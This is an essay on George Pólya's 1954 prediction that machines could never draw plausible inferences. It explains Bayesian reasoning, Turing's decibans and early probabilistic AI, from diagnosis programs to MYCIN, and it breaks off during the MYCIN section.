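# Overconfident pessimism about AI: the prediction that machines could never reason with probabilities, and what its failure tells forecasters

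## What the prediction said, and what probabilistic reasoning is

Overconfident pessimism is the mistake of being surer that a technology will not arrive than the evidence allows. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced artificial intelligence, named the mistake in *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012), a short essay on the discussion site LessWrong. The essay opens with three failed predictions, including Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power in 1933 and Wilbur Wright's guess in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. The first prediction it lists is about AI and comes from George Pólya, a Stanford mathematician who wrote several books on how mathematicians find their results. In 1954 Pólya wrote that people could build a machine to make deductions but could never build one to draw plausible inferences. Thirty-four years later,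 the computer scientist Judea Pearl published the book that, by Muehlhauser's account, began a probabilistic revolution in AI.

Whether the prediction failed, and how badly, depends on what Pólya was denying.

### The wording

The sentence appears on page 116 of *Patterns of Plausible Inference*, the second volume of Pólya's *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*. The philosopher David Corfield quotes it with the line before it in *Bayesianism in Mathematics* (2001). Pólya first writes, "A person has a background, a machine has not." He then grants that "you can build a machine to draw demonstrative conclusions for you", but adds, "I think you can never build a machine that will draw plausible inferences."

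Muehlhauser's version omits the line about background and replaces two adjectives, with the new words in square brackets. Changing "demonstrative" to "deductive" is harmless, because Pólya used "demonstrative reasoning" to mean deduction. Changing "plausible" to "probabilistic" alters the claim. Pólya used "plausible inference" for nearly all reasoning outside proof, but a LessWrong reader in 2012 would have taken "probabilistic inference" to mean calculating with probabilities, which computers were already doing routinely.

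Pólya did not equate plausible reasoning with probabilistic reasoning. His denial comes in the chapter where he compares his rules of plausible reasoning with the calculus of probability. *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* (Podobnik and Živko, 2005) reports that he found the two in close agreement. But he held that the calculus should apply to plausible reasoning only qualitatively, without numerical values. So he knew the mathematics that later programs would use, but he thought it could show only which way a belief should move, not how far.

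Muehlhauser's substitution still has some support. He had in mind Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), which is subtitled *Networks of Plausible Inference* and whose abstract offers computational methods for "plausible reasoning under uncertainty". Pearl had read Pólya closely, according to Corfield. Pearl, at least, took his networks to be about the kind of reasoning Pólya had named.

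### Demonstrative and plausible reasoning

In *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, the first volume of the work, Pólya explains the distinction through examples. A mathematical proof is demonstrative reasoning, while the physicist's experimental evidence, the lawyer's circumstantial evidence, the historian's documents and the economist's statistics belong to plausible reasoning. He calls the demonstrative kind "safe, beyond controversy, and final" and the plausible kind "hazardous, controversial, and provisional". But deduction alone yields no new knowledge about the world, and even mathematicians rely on plausible reasoning most of the time, since they have to guess a theorem before they can prove it. Pólya also thought that no theory of plausible reasoning could be as clear or as widely accepted as logic. Seventy years later, *The Principles of Probability* (2025) makes much the same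 point, that inductive reasoning still has no formalization that everyone accepts.

One premise is enough to show the difference. Take "if A is true, then B is true". Deduction permits two moves from here. On learning that A is true, you may conclude B; on learning that B is false, you may conclude that A is false. But suppose you learn that B is true. Deduction now gives you nothing, and anyone who concludes A commits a textbook fallacy, affirming the consequent. Pólya's observation was that B still counts for something:

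> A implies B.
> B is true.
> Therefore A is more credible.

Pólya called this the fundamental inductive pattern. The physicist Edwin Jaynes illustrates it with the weather in *Probability Theory* (2003), which took many of its ideas from Pólya. Let A be "it will start to rain by ten o'clock at the latest" and B "the sky will cloud over before ten". Clouds at a quarter to ten do not prove that rain is coming, but a sensible person may change plans, and more readily if the clouds are very dark.

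A plausible inference has both a direction (whether the evidence makes a conclusion more or less credible) and a strength (how much). Pólya based his contrast with deduction on this distinction, in the pages leading up to his remark about machines. In Corfield's summary of those pages, a deduction is the same for every reasoner and every subject, needs nothing beyond its premises, and stays settled once made. In a plausible inference, only the direction is the same for every reasoner. The strength depends on what else the reasoner knows, and new information can always reopen the question. Pólya called this other knowledge the "background" and thought a machine lacked it.

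The pattern, as Polya stated it, has a gap, which Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau point out in *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles. In their example, trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every fifteen minutes on Mondays, and they are running every fifteen minutes today. This doesn't make it more credible that today is Monday if the trains run every fifteen minutes all week. We need numbers to work out exactly when the pattern holds, and how strongly.

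### Degrees of belief and Bayes' theorem

The Bayesian approach expresses a degree of belief as a probability, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given that B is true. Two rules govern these numbers. The sum rule makes the probabilities of A and of not-A add up to 1. The product rule gives the probability that A and B are both true, and one can work it out in either order:

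P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The usual argument that beliefs should obey these rules is a theorem of Richard Cox, which Podobnik and Živko prove in full. Suppose that degrees of belief are real numbers, that they respond to evidence in the direction common sense expects, and that two valid routes to a conclusion always give the same result. Then the numbers must follow the sum and product rules, or a rescaled version of them. Jaynes concluded from this in *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?* that probability theory is the only consistent set of rules for plausible reasoning. The argument depends most on the assumption that degrees of belief are real numbers, which Pólya resisted. Podobnik and Živko, citing Cox, also doubt that every reasonable expectation has a precise numerical value.

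Bayes' theorem follows from the product rule by dividing through by P(B):

P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B)

P(A) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(B | A) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(A | B), is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. Bayesian inference means computing a posterior this way.

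Pólya's pattern follows as a special case. If A implies B, the likelihood is 1, and the posterior is P(A) divided by P(B). When P(B) is less than 1, dividing by it makes A more probable, and the increase is larger the more surprising B was. If B was already certain, P(B) is 1 and the probability of A doesn't change. Suppose you have lost track of the days and give Monday a probability of 1/7. If the frequent trains run only from Monday to Friday, P(B) is 5/7, and seeing them raises the probability of Monday to 1/5. If they run every day, it stays at 1/7. The pattern therefore holds only if B was not already certain and A was not already ruled out.

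Whether B was already certain depends on everything else you know. Pearl objected to Pólya on these grounds, and Corfield illustrates the objection with a lawn sprinkler. Rain makes grass wet, so wet grass ought to make rain more credible. But if you can see the sprinkler running, you would expect the grass to be wet anyway, so wet grass is no longer a reason to think it rained.

In most cases, the hypothesis makes the evidence likely rather than certain. For example, suppose one person in a hundred has a certain disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of the people who have it (the true-positive rate) and 5% of the people who don't (the false-positive rate). If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

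Imagine 10,000 people. A hundred have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. The other 9,900 do not have it, and 5% of them, 495 people, test positive as well. That makes 585 positive results, of which 90 are correct, or about 15%. Bayes' theorem does the same sum with proportions:

0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

The positive result makes the disease about fifteen times more probable, but the person is still probably healthy. Healthy people outnumber sick people by so much that even a small false positive rate produces most of the positive results.

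The result depends heavily on the inputs. In a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same positive result brings the probability to about 82%. Two doctors who agree about the test but disagree about how common the disease is will both raise their estimates but end far apart, which matches Pólya's point about direction and strength. If the person in the original example tests positive a second time, the probability rises to about 77%, provided that the second test errs independently of the first. If something in this person's blood causes a false positive every time, the repeat adds almost no information. Bayes' theorem cannot determine whether the errors are independent. As Podobnik and Živko point out, the sum and product rules only relate probabilities to one another, so the starting values have to come from somewhere else.

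### Three things a machine might do

The meaning of Pólya's prediction depends heavily on where the probabilities come from. "A machine draws probable inferences" can describe at least three achievements.

**Computing from a supplied model.** A person types in 1%, 90% and 5%, and the machine returns 15.4%. The person has chosen the hypothesis, decided what counts as evidence and provided every number. Pólya can hardly have meant to deny that a machine could do this, at least for one disease and one test, because he knew the formula, and applying it takes a few multiplications, an addition and a division.

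Such a machine arguably does only what he had already conceded machines could do. The philosopher David Miller holds in *Machine Guessing* that managing degrees of belief is entirely deductive, carried out within probability theory. Given the three inputs, 15.4% follows necessarily. Miller quotes and rejects the view of Rudolf Carnap, the best-known builder of inductive logics. Carnap thought the essential point of inductive reasoning was to determine probability values, and that drawing conclusions was secondary. If so, a machine that prints 15.4% has done the essential part. Both descriptions seem right but incomplete. The number follows deductively from the model, but the belief about the patient remains provisional because another test would change it.

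**Learning the model from data.** The machine receives the records of 10,000 past patients, counts how many had the disease and how many of those tested positive, and calculates the three percentages itself. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) similarly describes some of the best-known applications of machine learning as statistical methods that look for rules that fit the existing data well rather than perfectly. Research on mechanized reasoning, by contrast, has concentrated on deduction. A machine that learns from data does have a kind of background, because past cases determine how strongly a new finding should count. But people still decide what goes into the records, and a program given only test results and diagnoses has no way to detect that a nurse swapped two samples.

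Probabilistic reasoning includes weighing mixed evidence on an open question, as in the example that opens Jaynes's book. A policeman on an empty street at night hears a burglar alarm and sees a masked man crawl out through the broken window of a jewellery shop with a bag full of jewellery. He decides at once that the man is dishonest. He is surely right to, but the conclusion does not follow with certainty from what he saw. The man might own the shop and be protecting his own stock, having come home from a masquerade party without his key just as a passing truck threw a stone through the window. Nobody has given the policeman a list of hypotheses or a table of likelihoods, and somebody has to think of the masquerade explanation before anyone can assign it a probability. His confidence also rests on experience he could not easily write down. Jaynes remarks that if policemen saw such scenes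 every night and the masked man always turned out to be innocent, they would soon learn to ignore them.

Jaynes disagreed with Pólya on the main point, since he wanted to know how one could build a machine that reasons plausibly. But in a passage that Corfield quotes, he sees little hope of using Bayes' theorem to put numbers on the standing of rival scientific theories, because a working scientist's situation is too complicated. He adds that the real difficulty is thinking of new alternatives that fit the facts better. Miller says more bluntly that hypotheses come from guesswork, which no procedure can replace. That philosophical claim applies to people as much as to computers, so it gives no reason to expect machines in particular to fall short. Jaynes's point is more useful here because it identifies a step that has to happen before Bayes' theorem can be applied.

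Most of Pólya's own examples involve that work. A lawyer with circumstantial evidence, a historian with a box of documents, and a mathematician still looking for the theorem to prove all start without a model.

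## The view that no machine could draw probable inferences, and early programs that did

Pólya explained his remark about machines in one sentence, the one about background. His two volumes contain a better case against a machine that could draw probable inferences, and philosophers of science had a further argument.

### Pólya's case

In the pages before the remark, Pólya calls the syllogism impersonal, universal, self-sufficient and definitive. Stevenson (2001) picked out these four words in *Questions about Polya's "Plausible Reasoning"*, a query to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. They read almost like a specification for a machine. If deduction is impersonal, it doesn't matter who or what performs it. If it is universal, one set of rules works for both geometry and law. If it is self-sufficient, the operator can type in everything the machine needs, and if it is definitive,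 the machine can print its answer and stop. In plausible reasoning, only the direction of an inference has these properties, because its strength depends on background that nobody can list in advance.

Pólya also regarded plausible reasoning as a skill. He writes in his preface that he knows of no foolproof way to learn guessing and can only offer examples, because people learn it "by imitation and practice", like any other practical skill. Logic separates valid proofs from invalid ones, whereas plausible reasoning has to separate more reasonable guesses from less reasonable ones, by standards he calls fluid. He reports that some philosophers think there are rules for induction and most scientists think there are none, and he suggests studying how people actually reason before trying to settle the question. A programmer in 1954 had to write down every step, and had little to work from if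 a man who had taught the skill for decades could not write it down.

He also held that probability fits plausible reasoning only qualitatively. This is a bigger obstacle to a reasoning machine than it might seem, because conflicting evidence can't be weighed by direction alone. Suppose dark clouds make rain more credible and a rising barometer makes it less credible. A machine that knows only these directions cannot determine whether you should take an umbrella. Nearly every real question has evidence on both sides, so a machine that didn't know how strong each piece of evidence was would almost never reach a conclusion.

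Each of these arguments rules out a different kind of machine. If nobody can put numbers on plausible reasoning, then even a machine that computes from a supplied model is useless, since nobody can supply the model. The point about background allows for that machine but counts against one that must find the relevant knowledge for itself. The point about skill counts against writing rules for open-ended reasoning, such as a historian's work with a box of documents. It is weaker against a machine that learns, because imitation and practice are ways of learning from examples, and Pólya gave no reason why only people could learn that way.

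Pólya's doubts about numbers have kept some support, although Corfield reports that Jaynes showed one of his main reasons for avoiding them to be mistaken. Even Podobnik and Živko, who set out to build a quantitative theory, advise against using numbers in some cases. When someone estimates a rate from a few counts with no prior knowledge of it, their basic requirements do not determine a single answer, and they think it may be best to keep the estimate qualitative until more data arrive. *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter from a book on induction, goes further and argues that no rules of inductive inference are universal, not even those of probability. Philosophers still take that position seriously, but it concerns rules that work everywhere, whereas a diagnosis program only has to work in a hospital.

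### Finding a hypothesis and computing its support

Carl Hempel gave the best-known version of the philosophers' argument in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), twelve years after Pólya, although the view is older. A mechanical rule of induction, he says, would lead from the data to the right hypothesis in a fixed series of steps, like the routine for multiplying whole numbers. He argues that no such routine can exist in general, because scientific theories use concepts that do not appear in the data. Physicists explain the light from hot gases in terms of electrons and nuclei, but neither appears in records of that light. A rule for getting from the records to the theory would have to invent those concepts. Hempel concludes that scientists invent theories to account for the facts and do not derive them from the facts.

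Hempel allowed for simple exceptions. If you measure a copper rod at several temperatures, a routine can draw a curve through the points, producing a general hypothesis about length and temperature. But that hypothesis contains no new concepts, and someone had already decided to measure temperature. This exception fairly describes much of what people now call machine learning, but Hempel thought it did not affect his main point.

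In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap had already divided the problem into two tasks. The first is to find a good hypothesis for a given body of evidence. The second is to compute how strongly given evidence supports a given hypothesis. Carnap agreed that no mechanical procedure could do the first. He thought the same was true of deduction, where no general procedure finds interesting theorems, and nobody takes that as an objection to logic. He assigned the second task to inductive logic and showed how to do it for simple formal languages.

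In the simplest of those languages, things either have some property or lack it. If s of the n things observed so far had the property, Carnap's preferred measure gives the next one a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of having it. If eight out of ten had it, the probability is 9/12, or 75%, which a desk calculator can work out. Strangely, though, in a universe with infinitely many things, the measure gives a scientific law that *all* of them have the property a probability of zero, no matter how many agreeing cases you have seen. Carnap accepted this and argued that in practice people need only confidence about the next few cases.

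Carnap, one of the leading philosophers of induction, applied the division to machines in his later *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966). Like Pólya, he did not believe a machine could invent new theories from observations, but he disagreed with Pólya about weighing them, believing that a more modest machine could compute the support for a theory it was given.

Hempel's argument about a machine that thinks up hypotheses shows only that no routine can guarantee the right theory, and people cannot guarantee it either. They guess, test, and throw most of the guesses away, and a program could do the same if it could generate guesses worth testing. Pólya's patterns were one source of such guesses. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for new concepts and conjectures in elementary mathematics. *AM article for AI Handbook* (1978) opens its account of the program with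 a section on plausible reasoning. Starting from elementary ideas about sets, AM reached the prime numbers and conjectured that every whole number factors into primes in only one way. Kochen and Resnick later described PM, which takes a goal such as finding a relation among the sides of a right triangle and makes conjectures by generalization, specialization and analogy, in patterns taken from Pólya.

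Both programs worked in a small part of mathematics where a machine can check many guesses with little computation. Kochen and Resnick say that a few simple ideas can capture much of this kind of reasoning, provided that the program has a knowledge base that is large enough, well organized and relevant. Such a knowledge base is close to what Pólya called a background, and here the programmers supplied it.

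### Scoring evidence in bans

Pólya's claim that nobody could put numbers on plausible reasoning was already false when he made it, though he could not have known how wrong it was. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and his statistical assistant I. J. Good used numerical scores for evidence at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

Their method is Bayes' theorem rewritten so that the user only has to add. The rewriting has two steps. First, replace probabilities with odds. If one person in a hundred has a disease, the odds are 1 to 99. Evidence then changes the odds by a single multiplication:

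odds after = odds before × P(evidence | hypothesis true) / P(evidence | hypothesis false)

For the earlier disease test, the fraction on the right is 0.90/0.05, or 18. So a positive result turns odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99, which is a probability of 15.4%, as before.

The second step is to take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Podobnik and Živko point out that the logarithm of a probability expresses a degree of belief just as well as the probability itself, and that people choose between them for convenience. Turing called a factor of ten a ban, after Banbury, the town where printers made the sheets for the work. A tenth of a ban is a deciban. The number of decibans in a factor is ten times its logarithm to base 10, so a factor of 10 is worth 10 decibans, a factor of 2 is worth about 3, and evidence that does not change the odds is worth 0. Good called this score the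 weight of evidence.

| | Decibans | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | −20.0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One positive result (+12.6) | −7.4 | 1 to 5.5 | 15% |
| A second, independent positive result (+12.6) | +5.2 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |

The same arithmetic helped against the German navy's Enigma cipher. The codebreakers slid one intercepted message along under another, looking for an offset at which the Enigma machine had been in the same position for both. At a correct offset, the aligned letters matched about once in 17 places, because German uses some letters much more than others. At a wrong offset, they matched about once in 26 places, as random letters would.

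Each match therefore favours the offset by a factor of 26/17, or 1.85 decibans. Each mismatch counts against it very slightly, by 0.09 decibans. Take an overlap of 100 letters with 10 matches. The matches contribute 18.5 decibans and the 90 mismatches take away 8.4, which leaves about 10. The offset is now ten times as likely, in odds, as it was before anyone compared the messages. If it started at 1 to 100 it is still probably wrong, and the codebreakers would want more evidence before spending machine time on it. (This simple version treats each letter as independent of its neighbours. In practice the codebreakers gave extra credit for several matches in a row.)

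This was plausible reasoning with numerical weights, on evidence that pointed both ways. Most of the scoring was routine. Once somebody had worked out the values, a clerk could add up the decibans from a table without knowing why they worked, and a machine could do the same. The letter frequencies came from counting, but people still supplied the hypotheses. Each hypothesis was an offset between two messages, and somebody had decided to look at offsets.

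Pólya could not have known about the codebreaking, which Britain kept secret until the 1970s. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ released Turing's paper on probability in cryptography only in 2012. But the theory was available in Good's book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), which left out its wartime use. Good bases numerical probability on judgments that certain alternatives are equally probable. He also discusses a non-numerical theory and the practical difficulties, so he didn't think the numbers were always easy to obtain.

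### Jaynes's robot

Jaynes had read Pólya's work and wanted to complete it. In 1957 he wrote *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?* at Stanford, where Pólya also worked. In it, he claimed that probability theory is the only consistent set of rules for such reasoning.

In his later book, Jaynes presents the idea as a design for an imaginary robot. The designer chooses the rules of its brain based on requirements that a sensible person would want to meet. Readers can compare the robot's reasoning with their own and reject it if they see no resemblance. Jaynes thought this avoided arguments about how human brains work, which he found heated and irrelevant to his question of how an ideal reasoner should think.

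The robot reproduces Pólya's patterns and adds the missing magnitudes. Bayes' theorem can be rearranged like this:

P(A | B) / P(A) = P(B | A) / P(B)

If A makes B more probable, then B makes A more probable by the same factor. This covers Pólya's fundamental pattern, in which A implies B, and a weaker one, in which A only makes B more likely. Jaynes uses the weaker pattern to describe the reasoning of the policeman outside the jewellery shop. The pattern looks weak when written in letters, but the policeman is almost certain of his conclusion, and the robot can show why.

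Suppose the policeman starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a man he meets at night is a burglar, and that the scene at the window is 100,000 times more probable if the man is a burglar than if he isn't. These figures are invented, but any remotely realistic ones would lead to the same conclusion. The odds become 100 to 1. In decibans, he began at −30 and the scene added 50, which brings him to 20. If policemen saw innocent men do this every night, the scene would be nearly as probable for an innocent man as for a burglar, so it would add almost nothing and he would walk on.

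Jaynes deals with Pólya's point about background by making every probability depend on a stated body of information, so a reasoner with a different background has different information. This applies to machines as well as people. Somebody still has to turn the background into numbers, however. Jaynes's 1957 paper describes the general problem of statistics as finding new principles for turning "raw" information into probabilities. He says that many such principles must exist, since our brains do this every day, but that nobody has discovered them yet.

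The robot also needs clear propositions. Jaynes lets it consider whether Beethoven and Berlioz ever met, even though nobody is likely to find out. He does not let it consider, at least to begin with, whether Beethoven's music has "a better sustained quality", because that isn't definitely true or false.

Mathematics, Pólya's own subject, raises a more awkward difficulty. Bayesians usually require logically equivalent statements to have the same probability. Corfield gives the example of someone who can bet, at the same odds, either that the trillionth decimal digit of π is a 9 or that it is one of the other nine digits. Anyone who hasn't calculated the digit should bet on the other nine. But the definition of π determines the digit, so if it is a 9, a perfectly consistent reasoner must already be certain of that, and the sensible bettor counts as irrational. By the same standard, a mathematician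 could never be unsure whether a theorem follows from the axioms, even though most of a mathematician's work involves that uncertainty.

So the robot, taken strictly, cannot do the reasoning that Pólya studied, because it would already know the answers. Corfield proposes dropping the requirement. He quotes Jaynes saying that two statements become equally plausible once somebody has *established* that they are equivalent, which leaves room for doubt until then. He also takes up Ian Hacking's 1967 suggestion that a person may know p, and know that p implies q, and still not know q because they haven't put the two together. This seems right, but it gives up part of what made the robot attractive, because the designer now has to decide how much logic the robot works out before it answers, and the rules of probability do not settle that.

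### Von Neumann's retort

Jaynes recalls hearing the mathematician John von Neumann give a talk on computers at Princeton in 1948. Someone in the audience asked whether it wasn't obvious that a mere machine couldn't really think. By his account, von Neumann replied that if the questioner would say precisely what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine to do just that.

We have the wording only from Jaynes's recollection, but the argument doesn't depend on who made it. A precise, step-by-step description of a task is already most of a program. Jaynes concludes that the only things machines can't do in principle are those we cannot describe in detail or that would take infinitely many steps. He replies to objections based on the limits of formal logic that the human brain already does the thing in question.

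Von Neumann's retort is decisive against someone who says that no machine could compute a probability, because the steps are in every textbook. It is less effective against Pólya, because it depends on having precise rules, and he said that plausible reasoning is a skill without agreed rules. He could accept everything von Neumann said and still expect no machine to reason plausibly, because nobody would ever come up with the description. The point about the brain is a better reply to him, since it shows that some physical system can draw plausible inferences. That makes "never" hard to defend, but it doesn't help predict when a machine would do it.

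Good discussed another solution in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He says that the difficulty of designing automata lies in "expressing in conscious terms what is unconscious". You can recognize a man's face without being able to draw it. One of the best breast-stroke swimmers at Good's school, an exceptionally intelligent boy, could not explain how he swam. If so much of a skill is never put into words, a programmer who waits for a precise description of it may never get one.

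Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a network of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells, was meant to avoid the wait. Rosenblatt wanted it to learn to tell squares from circles from examples, with its correct responses reinforced, without anyone first defining a square. Good was interested but unconvinced. Rosenblatt had recently told a symposium that his new mathematical work replaced the earlier work and was also incorrect, and as far as Good knew, nobody had properly reported the experimental results.

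Good proposed that a machine might get its priors from the simplicity and cogency of each hypothesis, and that Bayes' theorem might then give an estimate of the hypothesis's final probability. He admitted that nobody had an adequate measure of simplicity. Until somebody found one, people would have to rely on the aesthetic pleasure they take in a simple idea, and he thought an automaton would need an equivalent, a tendency to reinforce the circuits that correspond to simple hypotheses. So within five years of Pólya's book, people were seriously proposing machines that learn and machines that favour some hypotheses over others, though the machines that worked did something more limited.

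### The first diagnosis programs

The early programs that drew probable inferences were in medicine. Diagnosis is a textbook example of plausible inference, and it suits a computer better than most other kinds because the possible diseases are already listed and hospitals keep records.

Robert Ledley, a dentist and physicist who had turned to computing, and the radiologist Lee Lusted published the design in *Science* in 1959, in "Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis." Their method applied logic first, then probability. With two diseases and two symptoms, a patient can have any of sixteen combinations. Medical knowledge rules out some of them, for instance if one of the diseases always causes a certain symptom. The patient's actual symptoms rule out more. If several combinations remain, Bayes' theorem ranks them by probability.

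Ledley and Lusted also explained why a hospital should store the probability of a symptom given a disease, rather than the probability of a disease given a symptom. They expected appendicitis to cause fever about as often everywhere, because that depends mostly on the body. But the chance that a patient with fever has appendicitis changes with the place and the season, because it depends on what other illnesses are going around. Keeping the two kinds of probability separate lets a hospital update the second without measuring the first again. Their article proposed the method with worked examples and did not report a program in use on a ward.

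Homer Warner and colleagues in Salt Lake City built a working program to diagnose congenital heart defects in children and adults, and described it in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (1961). Their table listed more than thirty diagnoses against about fifty findings, including symptoms, heart murmurs and features of the electrocardiogram. Each cell held the probability of that finding in a patient with that defect. For a new patient, the computer started with how common each defect was and multiplied that by the probability of each finding.

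An example with made-up numbers shows the calculation. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have defect X and 5% have defect Y. Blue skin occurs in 20% of patients with X and 90% of patients with Y. A certain murmur occurs in 50% of patients with X and 60% of patients with Y. A patient has both blue skin and the murmur.

X: 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.010

Y: 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.027

If X and Y are the only candidates, Y has a probability of 0.027/0.037, or 73%, even though X is twice as common. The multiplication is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know which defect the patient has, knowing about the murmur doesn't help you predict the skin finding. The group reported that the program did about as well as experienced heart specialists.

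*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (1972), by F. T. de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds, reported the clearest comparison with doctors. Sudden pain in the abdomen may mean appendicitis, a perforated ulcer, or nothing that needs surgery, and the surgeon has to decide quickly. The team followed 304 patients as they arrived, without picking suitable cases. Doctors examined each patient and recorded the findings, and the computer applied Bayes' theorem to those findings. The computer's diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient, a difference of 37 patients.

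Doctors still examined the patients. The computer received a completed form and chose from a short list of diseases. De Dombal's team expected the system to be of practical value in only a small percentage of cases. But the program outperformed senior clinicians at the step from findings to diagnosis, which is the plausible inference.

A second Leeds paper from the same year helps to show why. David Leaper and colleagues ran the program on 472 patients with two sets of probabilities. With probabilities from the records of 600 earlier patients, it was right about 91% of the time. With the clinicians' own estimates, its accuracy fell to about 82%, close to what the clinicians managed unaided. The program and the patients were the same, so the advantage came mostly from counting past cases. This supports Pólya's view that the strength of an inference depends on the reasoner's background, since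 the 600 patient records were a better background than the doctors' memories.

Other hospitals that tried the Leeds system, however, did not get the same accuracy, even after they adjusted for how common each disease was in their area. Ledley and Lusted had expected the link from disease to symptom to carry over from place to place. Apparently it did so only in part, perhaps because doctors in different hospitals ask different questions and record the answers differently. The program had no way to detect this mismatch, which a doctor who moved to Copenhagen would notice within weeks.

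### The figure of 34 years

*Overconfident Pessimism* counts 34 years from Pólya's statement in 1954 to Pearl's book in 1988, but machines drew probabilistic inferences before then. If the claim is that no machine could compute a probability from a model that people supply, Warner's program had refuted it by 1961, after seven years. The method was older than the claim, since clerks at Bletchley Park were adding up decibans more than a decade before Pólya's book came out. If the machine's numbers must come from counted cases, the Leeds trial had refuted the claim by 1972, after 18 years.

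AI researchers changed their minds about probability around 1988. That change is worth dating, but the date doesn't show when machines could first draw probable inferences. Muehlhauser's entry for Rutherford has the same problem. He says Rutherford dismissed atomic power 18 years before the first nuclear reactor went online, which fits the first reactor to generate electricity, in 1951. But Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had a reactor running in December 1942, nine years after the dismissal.

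If the pessimists meant what Muehlhauser takes them to mean, the earlier dates make them look worse, because a prediction of "never" that fails after seven years is a bigger mistake than one that fails after 34. But the version of Pólya's claim that failed soonest is also the one he is least likely to have held. Neither the Salt Lake City program nor the Leeds program ever suggested a disease that wasn't on its list.

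## The view that AI should not use probability

The hospital programs of the 1960s and early 1970s used Bayes' theorem, and in one trial outperformed senior doctors, but few AI researchers adopted the method. From about 1969 to 1985, most of the field thought that a machine could handle uncertainty but that probability theory was the wrong way to do it. This denial was narrower than Pólya's because it concerned only a method, and many who made it were building machines to draw plausible inferences by other means.

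### Numbers that nobody has

John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, and Patrick Hayes stated the objection in "Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence" (1969). They wanted to write a machine's knowledge as sentences of logic, so that it could deduce what to do. One of their examples is a plan to start a conversation by looking up someone's number in the telephone book and dialing it. The plan usually works, but the page may be missing, or the other person may have just got a telephone. They list seven exceptions and point out that anyone could think of more, so nobody can write a rule that excludes them all.

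Probability seems a natural way to express "usually", and McCarthy and Hayes accepted that their system would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events. But they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence. They couldn't see how to assign one to sentences about "all" or "some" things in a way that matched how strongly people believe them. They also thought that the information needed to assign probabilities "is not ordinarily available". Someone about to make a call dials without having a figure for the chance that the page is missing, and a language that requires the figure can't express what that person knows. McCarthy and Hayes proposed adding words such as "normally" and "probably" to logic instead, and warned readers that the idea might prove useless.

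Anthony Gorry came to distrust Bayesian programs after building them. At MIT in the late 1960s, he wrote a diagnosis program that applied Bayes' theorem after each answer and chose its next question by weighing what the answer might reveal against the cost of getting it. By 1973 he thought this left out too much. The program had a table of probabilities, whereas a specialist also knew how a disease develops and could explain a recommendation to a colleague. Gorry turned to AI methods for storing that knowledge, and his group's later programs relied on experts' rules of thumb and descriptions of diseases.

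### Counting the numbers

McCarthy and Hayes did not say how many numbers were missing. For one disease and 20 findings, each either present or absent, a complete probabilistic model is a joint distribution, a table that gives a probability to each of the 2^21, or 2,097,152, combinations of the 21 variables. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the last follows from the rest, and somebody must supply the other 2,097,151. Each further finding doubles the table, so with 30 findings it has more than two billion entries.

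No hospital could fill in such a table. The 20 findings alone can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and the Leeds team had records of 600 patients. Even if each patient had a different combination, more than 99.9% of the combinations would have had no patient. The table is also slow to use. If a doctor has checked five of the findings, the other 15 can combine in 32,768 ways, and the computer has to add up that many entries for patients with the disease and as many again for patients without it.

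The Salt Lake City and Leeds programs avoided this by assuming that findings are conditionally independent given the disease. The model then requires the prior, plus a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate for each of the 20 findings, which comes to 1 + 2 × 20 = 41 numbers.

But the independence assumption was often false. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain infection, and fever is three times as common among them as among other patients. Fever then raises the odds of infection from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If chills are also three times as common, the program multiplies the odds by three again and reaches 50%. But if chills and fever almost always occur together, the probability should stay near 25% because chills add almost no information.

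Even with the assumption, a model that covers many diseases needs many estimates. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, J. Barclay Adams (1976) thought that most realistic applications would need an unmanageable number of them. So AI researchers seemed to have to choose between a correct model with too many probabilities to estimate and a usable one that was wrong. There are many models in between, in which some findings depend on each other and most do not, but researchers had no good general way to write them down or compute with them until Bayesian networks.

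### MYCIN and its certainty factors

The best-known alternative to probability came from MYCIN, a program Edward Shortliffe wrote for his doctorate at Stanford in the early 1970s. MYCIN identified the bacteria causing severe infections such as meningitis and recommended antibiotics. Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan described its method for handling uncertainty in *A model of inexact reasoning in medicine* (1975).

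MYCIN stored its knowledge as rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". The team obtained these rules by interviewing specialists, who hedged them with phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to". According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the team's 1984 book about MYCIN, the team first planned to turn these phrases into probabilities and combine them with Bayes' theorem.

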